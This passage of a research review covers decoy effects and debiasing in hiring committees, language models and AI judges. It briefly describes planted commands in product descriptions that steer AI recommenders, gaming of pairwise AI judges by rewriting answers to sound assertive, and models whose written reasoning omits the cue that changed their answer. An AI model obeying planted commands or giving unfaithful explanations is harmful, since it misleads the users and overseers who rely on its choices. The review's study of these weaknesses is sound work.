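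Culpepper and colleagues observed 64 committee meetings, job talks and other sessions across five hiring searches at four universities. Rubrics seemed to help most when members agreed beforehand what each criterion meant, as the chemical engineering committee did by scoring a few sample applicants and comparing the results. On another committee, separate scoring revealed a bias that the members might never have noticed otherwise. One member gave an applicant a far higher score than the others did and, when asked why, admitted doing it on purpose because the applicant did similar research.

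Committees also worked around their rubrics. The environmental engineers interviewed some applicants because members were excited about them, regardless of their scores. The plant biologists gave three teaching criteria equal weight in their rubric, but mostly discussed whether applicants could teach particular courses. The chemical engineers let applicants with one prestigious award advance even when their other scores were low.

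The rubrics mattered less as the searches went on. By the final round, members were discussing applicants' energy levels, accents and apparent interest in the job, none of which the rubrics mentioned. Choosing among three or four finalists is much closer to the job experiment than sifting hundreds of files is, but by that stage a committee has largely stopped using its rubric. The rubric may therefore do little to prevent a decoy effect.

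The observations show how committees used rubrics but not what effect the rubrics had, because all five committees had one and the researchers often lacked the scores or reliable information on applicants' race and gender. Women were chosen in two of the searches and a Latino man in one, but nobody knows whom the same committees would have chosen without a rubric.

### Accountability for pay

In *Accounting for the Gap*, Castilla (2015) studied performance-related rewards for almost 9,000 employees of one large private company, before and after senior managers introduced procedures to make reward decisions more accountable and transparent. Before the change, women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States received smaller rewards than US-born white men with the same performance score, job, work unit and manager and similar qualifications. The gap shrank after the change.

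The comparison is unusually close because it accounts for differences in job, manager and measured performance. But the company introduced accountability and transparency together, so their effects can't be separated. The study also had no similar company without these changes to compare against, so something else that happened over the same years could have narrowed the gap.

The measure also misses bias in the performance scores themselves, because it compares only people with equal scores. Suppose a manager used to give a woman the same score as a man but a smaller raise, and now gives her a lower score and the raise that goes with it. The gap at equal scores disappears, but her pay stays the same. To rule this out, researchers have to track the scores as well as the raises.

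This result differs from that of the decoy experiments, where accountability did not help, possibly because the audience here could check decisions against a standard. A senior manager who sees two people with the same performance score and different raises can ask why. The audiences in the decoy experiments had no such standard for judging a choice between interest and promotion. If this explanation is right, accountability needs a benchmark that exposes the error.

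### Where field and laboratory evidence meet

Field and experimental evidence both suggest that setting criteria in advance helps. The hiring committees that agreed early on how to define their criteria seemed to argue less about favourites, and committing to criteria beforehand reduced bias in the police chief experiment. Both results are weak. The evidence for structured interviews is much stronger, but it concerns accuracy more than bias.

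Field studies of decoys have found far smaller effects than the 9-point average that Huber and colleagues found in 1982. This suggests that the laboratory results apply best to unfamiliar options presented in a short table of figures. Organisations produce many such tables. A hiring rubric or a tender scored on price and quality turns people or products into rows of numbers, the format in which Frederick and colleagues did find the effect. Structured criteria may therefore make a decoy easier to spot and more likely to influence the choice, unless the committee calculates totals. Seeing finalists side by side may also matter, since it made employers in the hiring simulation pay more attention to scores.

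A public purchasing office could test for a decoy effect without inventing fake bids. For half of its tenders, chosen at random, software would remove every bid that another bid beats on all the published criteria before the panel saw the list. The panels would otherwise work as usual. If panels that saw the full list chose bids that beat another bid on every criterion more often than panels that saw the shortened list, the office would have found a decoy effect with real money at stake and tested a remedy for it in the same experiment.

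## Tests of decoys and debiasing methods in language models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, showed a clear decoy effect when choosing job candidates, and a long warning about decoys did not reliably reduce it. Two later tests on other systems did not find the effect, though neither closely matches the hiring test. Most research on debiasing language models concerns other biases, such as anchoring and stereotyping. Warnings and guided revision reduced some of these, but longer reasoning did not reliably help.

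### How to run a decoy test on a model

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter and hire one person for each of six jobs, including a nursing job.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 years | 6 years | Target |
| Second | 6 years | 3 years | Competitor |
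| Third | 2 years | 5 years | Decoy |

The target has more experience of both kinds than the decoy, while the competitor has less patient care experience than the decoy. The control prompt listed only the target and the competitor. If adding the decoy makes the model more likely to choose the target, its choices violate regularity.

An earlier trial does not affect a model's answer unless the researcher includes it in the prompt, so the same model can answer both versions of a choice without the memory problem that affected Huber and colleagues' retest. It can also answer the same prompt hundreds of times. A language model produces text by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and drawing one. For GPT-3.5, Valkanova and Yordanov read the probabilities of the letters A, B and C. These were not available for GPT-4, so they collected 100 answers for each order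 of the candidates.

Three candidates can appear in six orders, and the researchers averaged over all of them. In one order of the nurse problem, GPT-4 almost never chose the target without the decoy and almost always chose it with the decoy, so a test that used only that order would have greatly exaggerated the effect. Other models also respond to position, but not always in the same direction. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), models acted as shopping agents choosing among three products. Being first on the list lowered a product's chance of selection by 31 percentage points with GPT-5 and 37 with DeepSeek R1. In *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B instead favored the first answer to opinion questions, choosing it 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance.

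Repeating a prompt many times gives a precise result for that prompt. With 600 answers, the standard error of the target's share is at most about two percentage points. But those 600 answers all concern the same vacancy, described in the same words. Researchers need to test many different jobs or products to find out whether a model is generally susceptible to decoys, or whether a remedy generally works.

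### Decoy effects in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Itzhak and colleagues reported the first of these results in 2023, with models that chose products by price and quality. They mainly studied how training a model to follow instructions changes its biases. According to Huang and colleagues, Itzhak's team found that this training amplifies some of them.

In the hiring test, the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target for all six jobs. It had a significant effect on GPT-4 for five of them, and its average effect was larger than on GPT-3.5. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, where the decoy had a lower degree than the target. When Valkanova and Yordanov gave the decoy the same degree as the target, the effect appeared for that job too.

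They also tried every other combination of qualifications for the third candidate. Adding a third candidate generally helped the target if only the target dominated it, helped the competitor if only the competitor did, and had little influence if both did. The shift therefore did not come just from lengthening the list. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, favouring the candidate with the most balanced qualifications.

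Gender also mattered, although it was irrelevant to the job. Valkanova and Yordanov indicated it only by writing "his" or "her". With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when they had the same gender. GPT-4 showed no consistent pattern across jobs.

Given these results, an applicant could manipulate a model that screens CVs by submitting a second, weaker CV under another name to make the real one look better. An old CV left in the database might have the same effect by accident.

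The prompt also described the two qualifications as equally important, so the models had weights before they reached the list of candidates. For the four jobs where both qualifications were in years, this meant that a year of one counted as much as a year of the other. But the target and competitor then have nine years each in total, so the target's dominance over the decoy can still break the tie. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model would resist the decoy if its criteria clearly favoured the competitor.

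### A warning about decoys

Valkanova and Yordanov then added a warning to the prompt. It explained the decoy effect and gave an example of a biased recruiter's choice. It also recommended setting criteria before looking at the candidates, comparing candidates in pairs, ignoring dominated candidates and taking time to decide. People are given similar advice.

The warning did not significantly reduce the effect in either model. With GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for some jobs, including house cleaner and social psychologist, and slightly increased it for others. Changing the description of the recruiter from a short label to a paragraph about fairness made no significant difference either.

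This is weak evidence that warnings fail, because the comparison used only six jobs and a strict significance threshold of .01. To reach that threshold, the average reduction had to be about 1.6 times its standard deviation across jobs. If a warning cut the effect by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across jobs, a study would need about 34 jobs to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, even at the usual threshold of .05.

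The experiment is even weaker evidence about the recommended precautions, because the models had to answer with a single letter and so could not write down criteria, work through the pairs or generate any reasoning first. It tested whether reading the advice changes a model's immediate answer, not what happens when a model carries out each step.

Describing a bias may also lead a model to copy it. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested this with loss aversion in *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026). They gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B summaries of scientific papers and asked whether the models would accept various bets on a coin toss. They used the answers to estimate how heavily each model weighted losses relative to gains, with 1 meaning equal weight. ChatGPT's figure was 1.09 without a paper, 1.79 after a summary reporting strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after one reporting almost none.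 Qwen's figures after the same two summaries were 1.17 and 1.05.

Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models to use only the information provided, which may have encouraged them to treat the reported behaviour as the expected answer. A warning about decoys instead advises against the biased choice, but it also describes that choice, which could weaken the advice. A test could compare the full warning with a version that has the same recommendations but no example.

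### Simulated consumers and newer systems

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, looked for the decoy effect in simulated consumers. To create each "digital twin", they gave a language model one person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to respond as that person would. They compared 501 people with their twins. Both people and twins chose among printers, televisions and phone plans described by price and quality, once from two options, once with a decoy and once with an extreme option. The researchers wrote new product descriptions, so the model could not have seen them in training.

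The people showed a significant decoy effect (p = .01). Their twins did not, and the estimated effect for them was in the opposite direction (p = .10). However, the twins chose the target far more often than the people did overall, which left little room for the decoy to raise the target's share. The result could therefore reflect a strong preference for one kind of product instead of resistance to decoys. The extreme option significantly lowered the target's share among the twins, which is the reverse of a compromise effect.

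Companies that test a product range on digital twins could therefore miss a decoy effect that real customers would show. Researchers also couldn't use these twins to test which remedies would help people, since there was no decoy effect to remove. The twins predicted individual choices only modestly well, matching their human counterparts on 59% of the choices with a decoy. Peng and colleagues compare this with 33% for picking at random among three options, but people seldom choose decoys, so guessing between the other two would be right almost half the time.

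*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a larger experiment on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The researchers made 299,463 calls to Jev, mostly asking it to sort messages by what the customer wanted. For each message, they listed the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third label. Jev's probabilities vary slightly for identical input, so they ran each set of options twice and subtracted this random variation from the results.

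Every kind of added label changed the odds between the two original labels, even an unrelated one that received almost no probability itself. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer and raised the odds of the correct one by about 10%, whereas an attraction effect would have lowered them. This is not a standard decoy test, because the added labels had no attributes such as price and quality, and neither original label strictly dominated them. But it does show that a model can be sensitive to irrelevant options without favouring the original option that most resembles them.

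Rajput and colleagues also tested a remedy, asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. This form of pointwise scoring almost eliminated the influence of the added options but lowered overall accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. With 128 options, choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 84.9% when Jev was given the whole list. As in the simulated hiring experiment by Bohnet and colleagues, judging options separately lost useful information.

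The loss of accuracy from scoring options separately may depend on how a system does it. Kev-4B, a smaller model that scores each option independently, got 74.7% of the difficult two-option cases right, slightly more than Jev's 72.9%. It fell behind only on longer lists, scoring 57.8% to Jev's 62.7% when there were 255 options, most of them unrelated to the message.

The shopping-agent experiment had no decoys, but its results suggest when they might work. Having the highest rating raised a product's chance of selection by 91 percentage points with GPT-5 and by 98 with o3, another OpenAI model, so a decoy is unlikely to change the choice unless the target and competitor have similar ratings. A test in which one product is clearly better rated could therefore show no effect even if decoys would sway the same agent when ratings are close.

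### Longer reasoning

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether raising the limit on a model's reasoning text reduces bias. The study covers anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias, but not the decoy effect.

Kraishan used five management scenarios for each bias. Every scenario had a neutral version and one with an irrelevant feature, such as an arbitrary starting number (the anchor) in the anchoring scenarios. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times on a numbered scale, for a total of 12,350 calls. The bias score is the change in the average answer divided by the length of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 11, for example, a shift from 5 to 6.6 gives a score of 0.16. A positive score means the answer moved in the direction people's answers typically move.

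The limits did not control reasoning equally well. The table shows the average number of tokens each model used.

| Model | Limit of 0 | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept reasoning even when their reasoning limit was zero, so Kraishan compared them with related models that do not produce separate reasoning. To study the effect of length, Kraishan used the number of tokens each model actually generated.

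Reasoning did not reduce bias in any of the four families. The average bias score, ignoring the direction of the shift, was 0.031 higher with reasoning than without (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). The scores also did not reliably fall as the amount of reasoning increased.

Claude provides the clearest evidence on reasoning length, because its reasoning ranged from nothing to about 800 tokens while the model stayed the same. Its bias score rose by an estimated 0.003 with each doubling of length. If the trend is a straight line, the reported test makes a fall of more than about 0.035 over the whole range unlikely. For comparison, scores in the other three families averaged between 0.24 and 0.30. The results don't cover reasoning of many thousands of tokens.

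Anchoring was the only bias that clearly went in the same direction as in people, with an average score of 0.163. Framing went in the opposite direction (−0.336), as did loss aversion on average, though its five scenarios gave very different results. A model that overreacts in the opposite direction is still responding to something irrelevant, and advice designed to correct the usual human error could make it worse.

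To reduce anchoring, Kraishan also asked the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered the average anchoring score on all five scenarios and in five of the seven models. But the reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the original effect, and narrowly missed significance (p = .057). The instruction is easy to add and worth testing on more scenarios, but this evidence suggests that most of the anchoring would remain.

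Other comparisons of reasoning models with ordinary ones give mixed results. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports only mild anchoring in reasoning models. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-14B with a version of similar size trained on the output of a reasoning model. When they added a command to choose a worse product to that product's description, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 8.5% in the ordinary model and from 91% to 45% in the reasoning-trained version. But when they added a false claim that a product was popular, the reasoning-trained version lost 21 points of accuracy and the ordinary model lost 16.

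Reasoning may help a model to recognise a planted command as irrelevant but not to discount a claim that looks like evidence. A decoy differs from both because everything in its description can be true. As in the petrol experiments, extra reasoning may help mainly when the model can calculate which option is better.

### Warnings about other biases

Tang and colleagues also tested warnings. They used GPT-4o as a recommender that picked the best research paper, job candidate or product from a short list. Each list had a known best option, and the others were only slightly worse. They then made one of the worse options more tempting, for example by adding a famous affiliation. In the warning, they asked the model to guard against such influences and focus on quality. The table shows how much accuracy changed when they added the tempting feature.

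| Task | Added feature | Change without warning, in points | Change with warning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Command to choose it | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| Papers | Famous affiliation | −10.0 | −3.5 |
| Papers | Claimed popularity | −8.0 | −4.5 |
| Hiring | Command to choose it | −20.5 | +0.5 |
| Hiring | Endorsement from an authority | −8.5 | −2.0 |
| Hiring | Famous university or employer | −10.0 | −1.0 |
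| Shopping | Command to choose it | −12.5 | −1.5 |
| Shopping | Claimed link to a top brand | −8.5 | −4.5 |
| Shopping | Claimed popularity | −19.5 | −8.5 |

The warning helped in all nine cases and reduced the average loss from 11.5 points to 3.0. The figures for individual cases are less certain. For instance, the command in the shopping task lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.5 points in the main experiment but by 12.5 in the test of the warning. The results also don't show whether the warning changed accuracy when there was nothing to warn about.

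This success may not carry over to decoys. GPT-4o could reach the right answer by ignoring a phrase in one option's description and judging the rest. In the nurse example, ignoring the decoy still leaves two candidates with equal totals and no correct choice between them.

The features lowered accuracy most when the options were close. In the hiring task, the best candidate met three criteria. A planted command lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 23.5 points when the rivals met two criteria, but had no effect when they met only one. A test with very unequal options can therefore make a model look resistant to a bias that would affect it in harder cases.

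Warnings have worked less well elsewhere. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) describes four instructions meant to stop models from favouring particular investment products, which told them to think step by step, treat each group fairly, answer quickly or act as a fair recommender. None significantly reduced the bias across all the models, and the bias index fell by an average of only 0.02. The instruction to treat groups fairly lowered the index more for GPT-3.5-Turbo (by 0.13) and Gemini-1.5-Flash (by 0.17).

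In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the benefit of debiasing instructions depended on the bias. The instructions made answers to opinion questions depend much less on the order of the options, and improved accuracy by 5.9% on questions that invite stereotypes. But accuracy fell by 4.4% on judgment problems, including anchoring and sunk costs. A general instruction to be unbiased therefore needs testing on each bias, including the decoy effect.

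### Revising answers and considering decisions together

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts for language models five methods that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In stereotype replacement, for example, the model checks whether an answer relies on a stereotype, considers why the stereotype may be wrong, and replaces it with an alternative based on evidence. In another method, the model looks for details about the individual, and in a third it takes that person's perspective.

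The researchers taught the methods by showing the model worked examples, training it on about 500 examples, or having it answer and then revise its answer in set steps. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B on five sets of questions about social stereotypes and compared the results with eleven existing debiasing methods. Revision with training and revision without it were the two best methods for every model. Training without revision gave smaller and less consistent gains. The best results combined an average bias of 2% with 90% accuracy on separate reasoning tests.

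The five psychological methods performed about equally well, so the benefit may come more from having the model check its answer for a named error than from the details of each method. On two of the five sets of questions, the ideal is to prefer the stereotyped sentence exactly half the time, which a model could also achieve by choosing at random. The good results on reasoning tests are evidence against a general loss of ability, but they don't rule out more random choices on the stereotype questions.

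A similar procedure for decoys would have the model choose, identify and remove any dominated options, and then choose again. Raj and colleagues did not test this. Revising the answer would be easier to justify for decoys than for many stereotypes, because a computer can check whether one option dominates another on the listed attributes. But if the remaining options are evenly matched, the model may repeat its first answer, especially if that answer is still in the prompt.

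Yechiam and Tarabeih asked ChatGPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B to consider several related decisions together. They first told the models about a fictional experiment in which most people had either avoided losses or sought gains. The models then accepted or rejected six bets, each with a 50% chance of winning $6 and a 50% chance of losing an amount between $2 and $7. Both models tended to copy the behaviour described, about as much when the experiment had 43 participants as when it had 10,583.

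In a follow-up, ChatGPT answered all six questions at once instead of one after another. The fictional experiment then influenced its choices only on the bet with equal gains and losses, where accepting and rejecting have the same expected value. Seeing the bets together may have made it easier to apply one rule to all of them. The follow-up tested one model on one kind of choice, and the paper is inconsistent about which of its experiments the follow-up repeats.

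For decoys, researchers could show a model two lists, one with a decoy for the target and one with a decoy for the competitor, and ask for both choices together. This could make any inconsistency obvious, but the model might also give matching answers only for the sake of consistency. Researchers could check for this by asking about the two main options alone in a new session.

### Changing the model's internal activity

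Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias without changing the prompt, using a technique called activation steering. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers calculated the average difference between the activations for prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and those for prompts that discouraged it, which gave a direction **v**. While the model answered new questions, they replaced the activations **h** in one layer with **h** − α**v**, where α sets the strength of the change.

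They used it on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B for four groups of biases, none of which included the decoy effect. The table shows how much the share of biased answers fell, averaged over both models, and how Qwen's performance on 25 other tests changed.

| Type of bias | Reduction in biased answers | Change in Qwen's general performance |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment, such as anchoring and sunk costs | 27.9% | −19.0 points |
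| Information processing, such as order effects in comparisons | 28.4% | −10.8 points |
| Social stereotypes | 29.7% | −0.3 points |
| Response habits, such as choosing the first answer | 26.0% | −1.1 points |

Llama's general performance fell by less than a point on average, but steering Qwen against judgment biases damaged its other abilities so much that the steering would be hard to justify in practice.

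The reductions in bias also depended little on the direction of steering. Directions learned from biased prompts reduced bias by only 1.6% more than random directions, and a direction learned from one type of bias worked about as well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual answers, which can lower a bias score without improving the choice. Huang and colleagues also tried many steering strengths and several layers on about 100 examples for each type of bias. Reporting the best settings from such a search tends to overstate how well they will work on new examples.

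Tang and colleagues retrained two 14-billion-parameter models on 50 hiring cases with explanations of why the best candidate was better, then tested them on 150 others. Before training, a false endorsement lowered the reasoning model's accuracy from 81.3% to 68.7%. After training, it lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 76.7%. Irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy to 60% both before and after training. The cases included no decoys, but similar training could work against them if the explanations showed why a dominated candidate should not affect the choice.

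### Justifying a choice and setting weights first

No experiment described here involved telling a model that someone would review its choice from a list with a decoy, or asking it to state how much weight it would give each criterion before it saw such a list. In the hiring test, the recruiter instructions mentioned fairness but not a reviewer. The recommendation to set criteria first came in the same prompt as the candidates, and the model had to answer with one letter.

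The timing of a justification matters more for a model than for a person. People who expect to explain a choice may prepare their reasons before they choose, but a model that gives its answer first has already fixed it by the time it generates its reasons. The justification can influence the model's choice only if it comes before the answer. Even then, it could strengthen the decoy effect, as accountability sometimes did in people, because an option that beats the decoy on both criteria is easy to justify.

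A model's justification is also an unreliable check for bias. Kraishan cites experiments by Turpin and others and by Chen and others in which a model's written reasoning often failed to mention a cue that had changed its answer. If an explanation leaves out the decoy, a recruiter cannot conclude that the decoy had no influence. Running the same choice with and without the decoy is a more direct check.

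Weights set in advance are easier to enforce with a model than with a person, because the researcher can withhold the candidates until the model has written the weights down. If the model gives clinical decision-making 60% and patient care 40%, the competitor scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, the target 4.2 and the decoy 3.2. Choosing the target would be an error by the model's own criteria, so researchers could measure accuracy as well as the decoy's influence.

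A useful experiment would compare how well a model resists decoys when it answers immediately, when it justifies its answer, when it is warned that someone will review its choice, and when it states a weight for each criterion in advance. In another version, a spreadsheet would use the model's weights to calculate the totals and pick the winner. If only the spreadsheet version resisted decoys, the model could still help set the criteria, but the employer should leave the final choice to the calculation.

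## Tests of rubrics and pairwise comparison in AI judges

Developers use AI judges to compare models, fill leaderboards and give feedback during training, so a biased judge can affect which models they release and how those models behave. Irrelevant features such as tone influenced judges more when they compared two answers than when they scored each answer alone. But on ordinary answers, pairwise verdicts agreed with people's preferences better than individual scores did. Rubrics improved some judgments but introduced new biases, such as favouring whichever score was listed first or last.

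### One answer or two at a time

Suppose a user asks for a three-paragraph explanation of how to pay taxes that includes the word "file". In pairwise grading, the judge receives the request with two answers and outputs "A", "B" or "tie". In pointwise grading, it receives the request with one answer and outputs a score, such as 5 out of 7. It scores the other answer in a separate call, and a program compares the two scores.

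In the earlier hiring tests, the models were given a short row of qualifications for each candidate. An AI judge has to work out an answer's strengths from its text, so tone and length can influence the verdict more.

### Irrelevant features and changed verdicts

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested four judges from the Llama and Qwen families on pairs of answers to general questions. Another model rewrote the answer each judge had ranked lower to sound more assertive, elaborate or agreeable, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its errors. The judges then preferred the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases under pairwise grading and 9% under pointwise grading. The gap was about as large for judges with at least 70 billion parameters as for those with 3 billion.

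The rewriting may have improved some answers, and a coarse score could miss the improvement, so a low rate of changed verdicts is not always a good sign. The three quite different kinds of rewriting each changed about 35% of pairwise verdicts, so part of the effect may come from having a capable model polish the text in any way. The experiment had no neutral rewrite to test this.

A second test avoids the problem by using 400 requests with formatting instructions that a program can check. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting. When two answers followed every instruction and differed only in style, judges who scored each answer separately gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, but judges who compared the two directly called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. When one answer broke one or two of its three instructions but sounded assertive, accuracy fell sharply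 in pairwise comparison and hardly changed in separate scoring.

Developers could exploit this weakness. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard more assertive, and those models climbed steeply in the pairwise ranking. The pointwise ranking changed much less.

### Picking a winner between similar answers

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers. Each model compared every pair 50 times and scored every answer 50 times on a ten-point scale. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, yet the models often picked a winner when comparing them. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's own most common verdict on that pair, and for 8 of the 29 pairs the share was above 20%.

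The judges may have been inventing differences, as Yagubyan suggests, but the scores may also have hidden real ones. Both sets of answers averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room to score the better answer higher. Each judge also gave the same verdict all 50 times on about a third of the pairs, which random choice would not produce. That consistency could reflect a real difference in quality or a stable bias. For example, GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred answer A on 21 of the 29 pairs. Yagubyan attributes this to A coming first, but also reports randomising the order, so the cause is unclear.

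Repeating the comparison reduces random variation. A majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run result 95% of the time on average, and the least stable pairs needed 15 runs. But repetition only identifies the verdict a judge gives most often. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of cases, and the two judges agreed on only 76% of pairs.

### Where direct comparison does better

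Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found earlier, in *The Comparative Trap*, that the better method depends on the answers being judged. One test set, LLMBar-Adversarial, has 319 pairs of answers in which one looks impressive but does not follow the instruction. The other, MT-Bench, has 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary answers from language models. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict. In the hybrid method, the judge analyses each answer separately, then compares the two using both analyses.

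| Judge | Misleading answers: pointwise | Misleading: pairwise | Misleading: hybrid | Ordinary answers: pointwise | Ordinary: pairwise | Ordinary: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

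On the misleading pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than chance in pairwise grading, so it must have favored the flawed answers. Stronger judges lost less accuracy. GPT-4o lost about two points, or six pairs out of 319, and newer models may lose even less on this test. However, the large judges in the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues had no such advantage, so using a stronger model is not a reliable remedy.

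Ties may explain part of the pairwise advantage on ordinary answers. The pointwise scores on that set were whole numbers, which often tie, and a tie counts as a mistake whenever the person preferred one answer. On the misleading pairs, Jeong and colleagues used finer scores, calculated from the probability the judge gave to each number.

The hybrid method beat pairwise grading on the misleading pairs with all four judges, and beat pointwise grading on the ordinary pairs. The separate analyses seem to matter more than the extra reasoning. When GPT-4o-mini explained its reasoning in an ordinary comparison, its accuracy on the misleading pairs fell from 68% to 63%. In 64 of the 100 wrong pairwise verdicts that the researchers read, the explanation correctly described the worse answer's weaknesses, but the judge gave them too little weight.

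### Swapping a third answer

When an AI judge ranks several answers at once, an irrelevant answer can change the order of the others. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank answers A, B and C, and then A, B and D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 10.5% of cases with the smaller model and 7.1% with the larger one. The rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5% when C or D came first in the list.

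These figures include any random variation between the two rankings. The researchers also did not choose C or D as a decoy, so the result does not show whether a third answer helps the one it resembles.

Comparing answers two at a time prevents a third answer from influencing the judge, but the results can be inconsistent. In about 11% of cases with the smaller model and 8% with the larger, the judge preferred answer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Pointwise scoring, which rates each answer separately, avoids both this inconsistency and the third answer's influence.

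### What rubrics improve

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several qualities such as clarity and accuracy, from atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no items.

Adding a rubric has made a modest difference. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six judges on 1,056 pairs of answers, with and without a rubric written by a language model. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.25 percentage points to a gain of 3.28, or about 35 more pairs judged correctly. Reference answers helped more, raising accuracy by up to 4.74 points.

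How the judge applies the rubric can matter more than whether it has one. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested RULERS, in which a model turns a human rubric into a checklist once and the judge uses it for every text. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence, which a program checks against the text where possible. If three items on organisation get 2, 1 and 0, the text has half the available points, or 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. A statistical model fitted to 200 texts with human scores then adjusts the results to the human scale.

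The table shows how closely GPT-4o-mini's scores agree with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The measure weights each disagreement by its square, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

| Texts | One overall score | One overall score, adjusted to the human scale | RULERS |
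|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Texts written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The judge had the rubric in all three columns, so the gains come from the checklist, the evidence and the adjustment. The adjustment alone accounts for much of the gain on summaries and texts written from data, but less than half of it on the two kinds of essay. With the smallest Llama judge, another checklist method did better than RULERS on summaries.

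### The order of scores and criteria

Even when an AI judge grades one answer at a time with a rubric (pointwise grading), the order of the score descriptions can affect which one it picks. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* identified this problem in 2025, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, measured it in six open-weight models. They rotated the five score options so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would then pick each position 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 28% of the time.

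Xu and colleagues then ranked four answers to each prompt, once by average score over ten rotated orders and once by average score over ten repeats of the usual order from 1 to 5. The top-ranked answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the test set. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties, since the usual order gives nearly the same whole number every time and averaging over different orders gives fractions. That would help explain why the top-ranked answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias.

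When the judge scored several criteria in one call, a criterion's place in the list also affected its average score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

Xu and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt. The table shows how much of the preference for certain score positions remained after each change, with the original prompt as 100%.

| Change to the prompt | Preference remaining |
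|---|---|
| Describe the scores in prose instead of a list | 121% |
| Tell the judge to ignore the order | 99% |
| Have the judge score again after seeing its first score | 94% |
| Have the judge check step by step | 92% |
| Show two worked examples, one at each end of the scale | 66% |

The instruction to ignore the order had almost no effect, much like the warning about decoys in the hiring test. Averaging over shuffled orders worked better, clearly improving agreement with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and test set, mostly for judges with a strong bias. It never clearly reduced agreement. Where it helped, three orders gave about two thirds of the benefit of ten, and five gave about 85%. Three- and five-point scales tended to produce less bias than two- and nine-point scales.

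### Grading items together or separately

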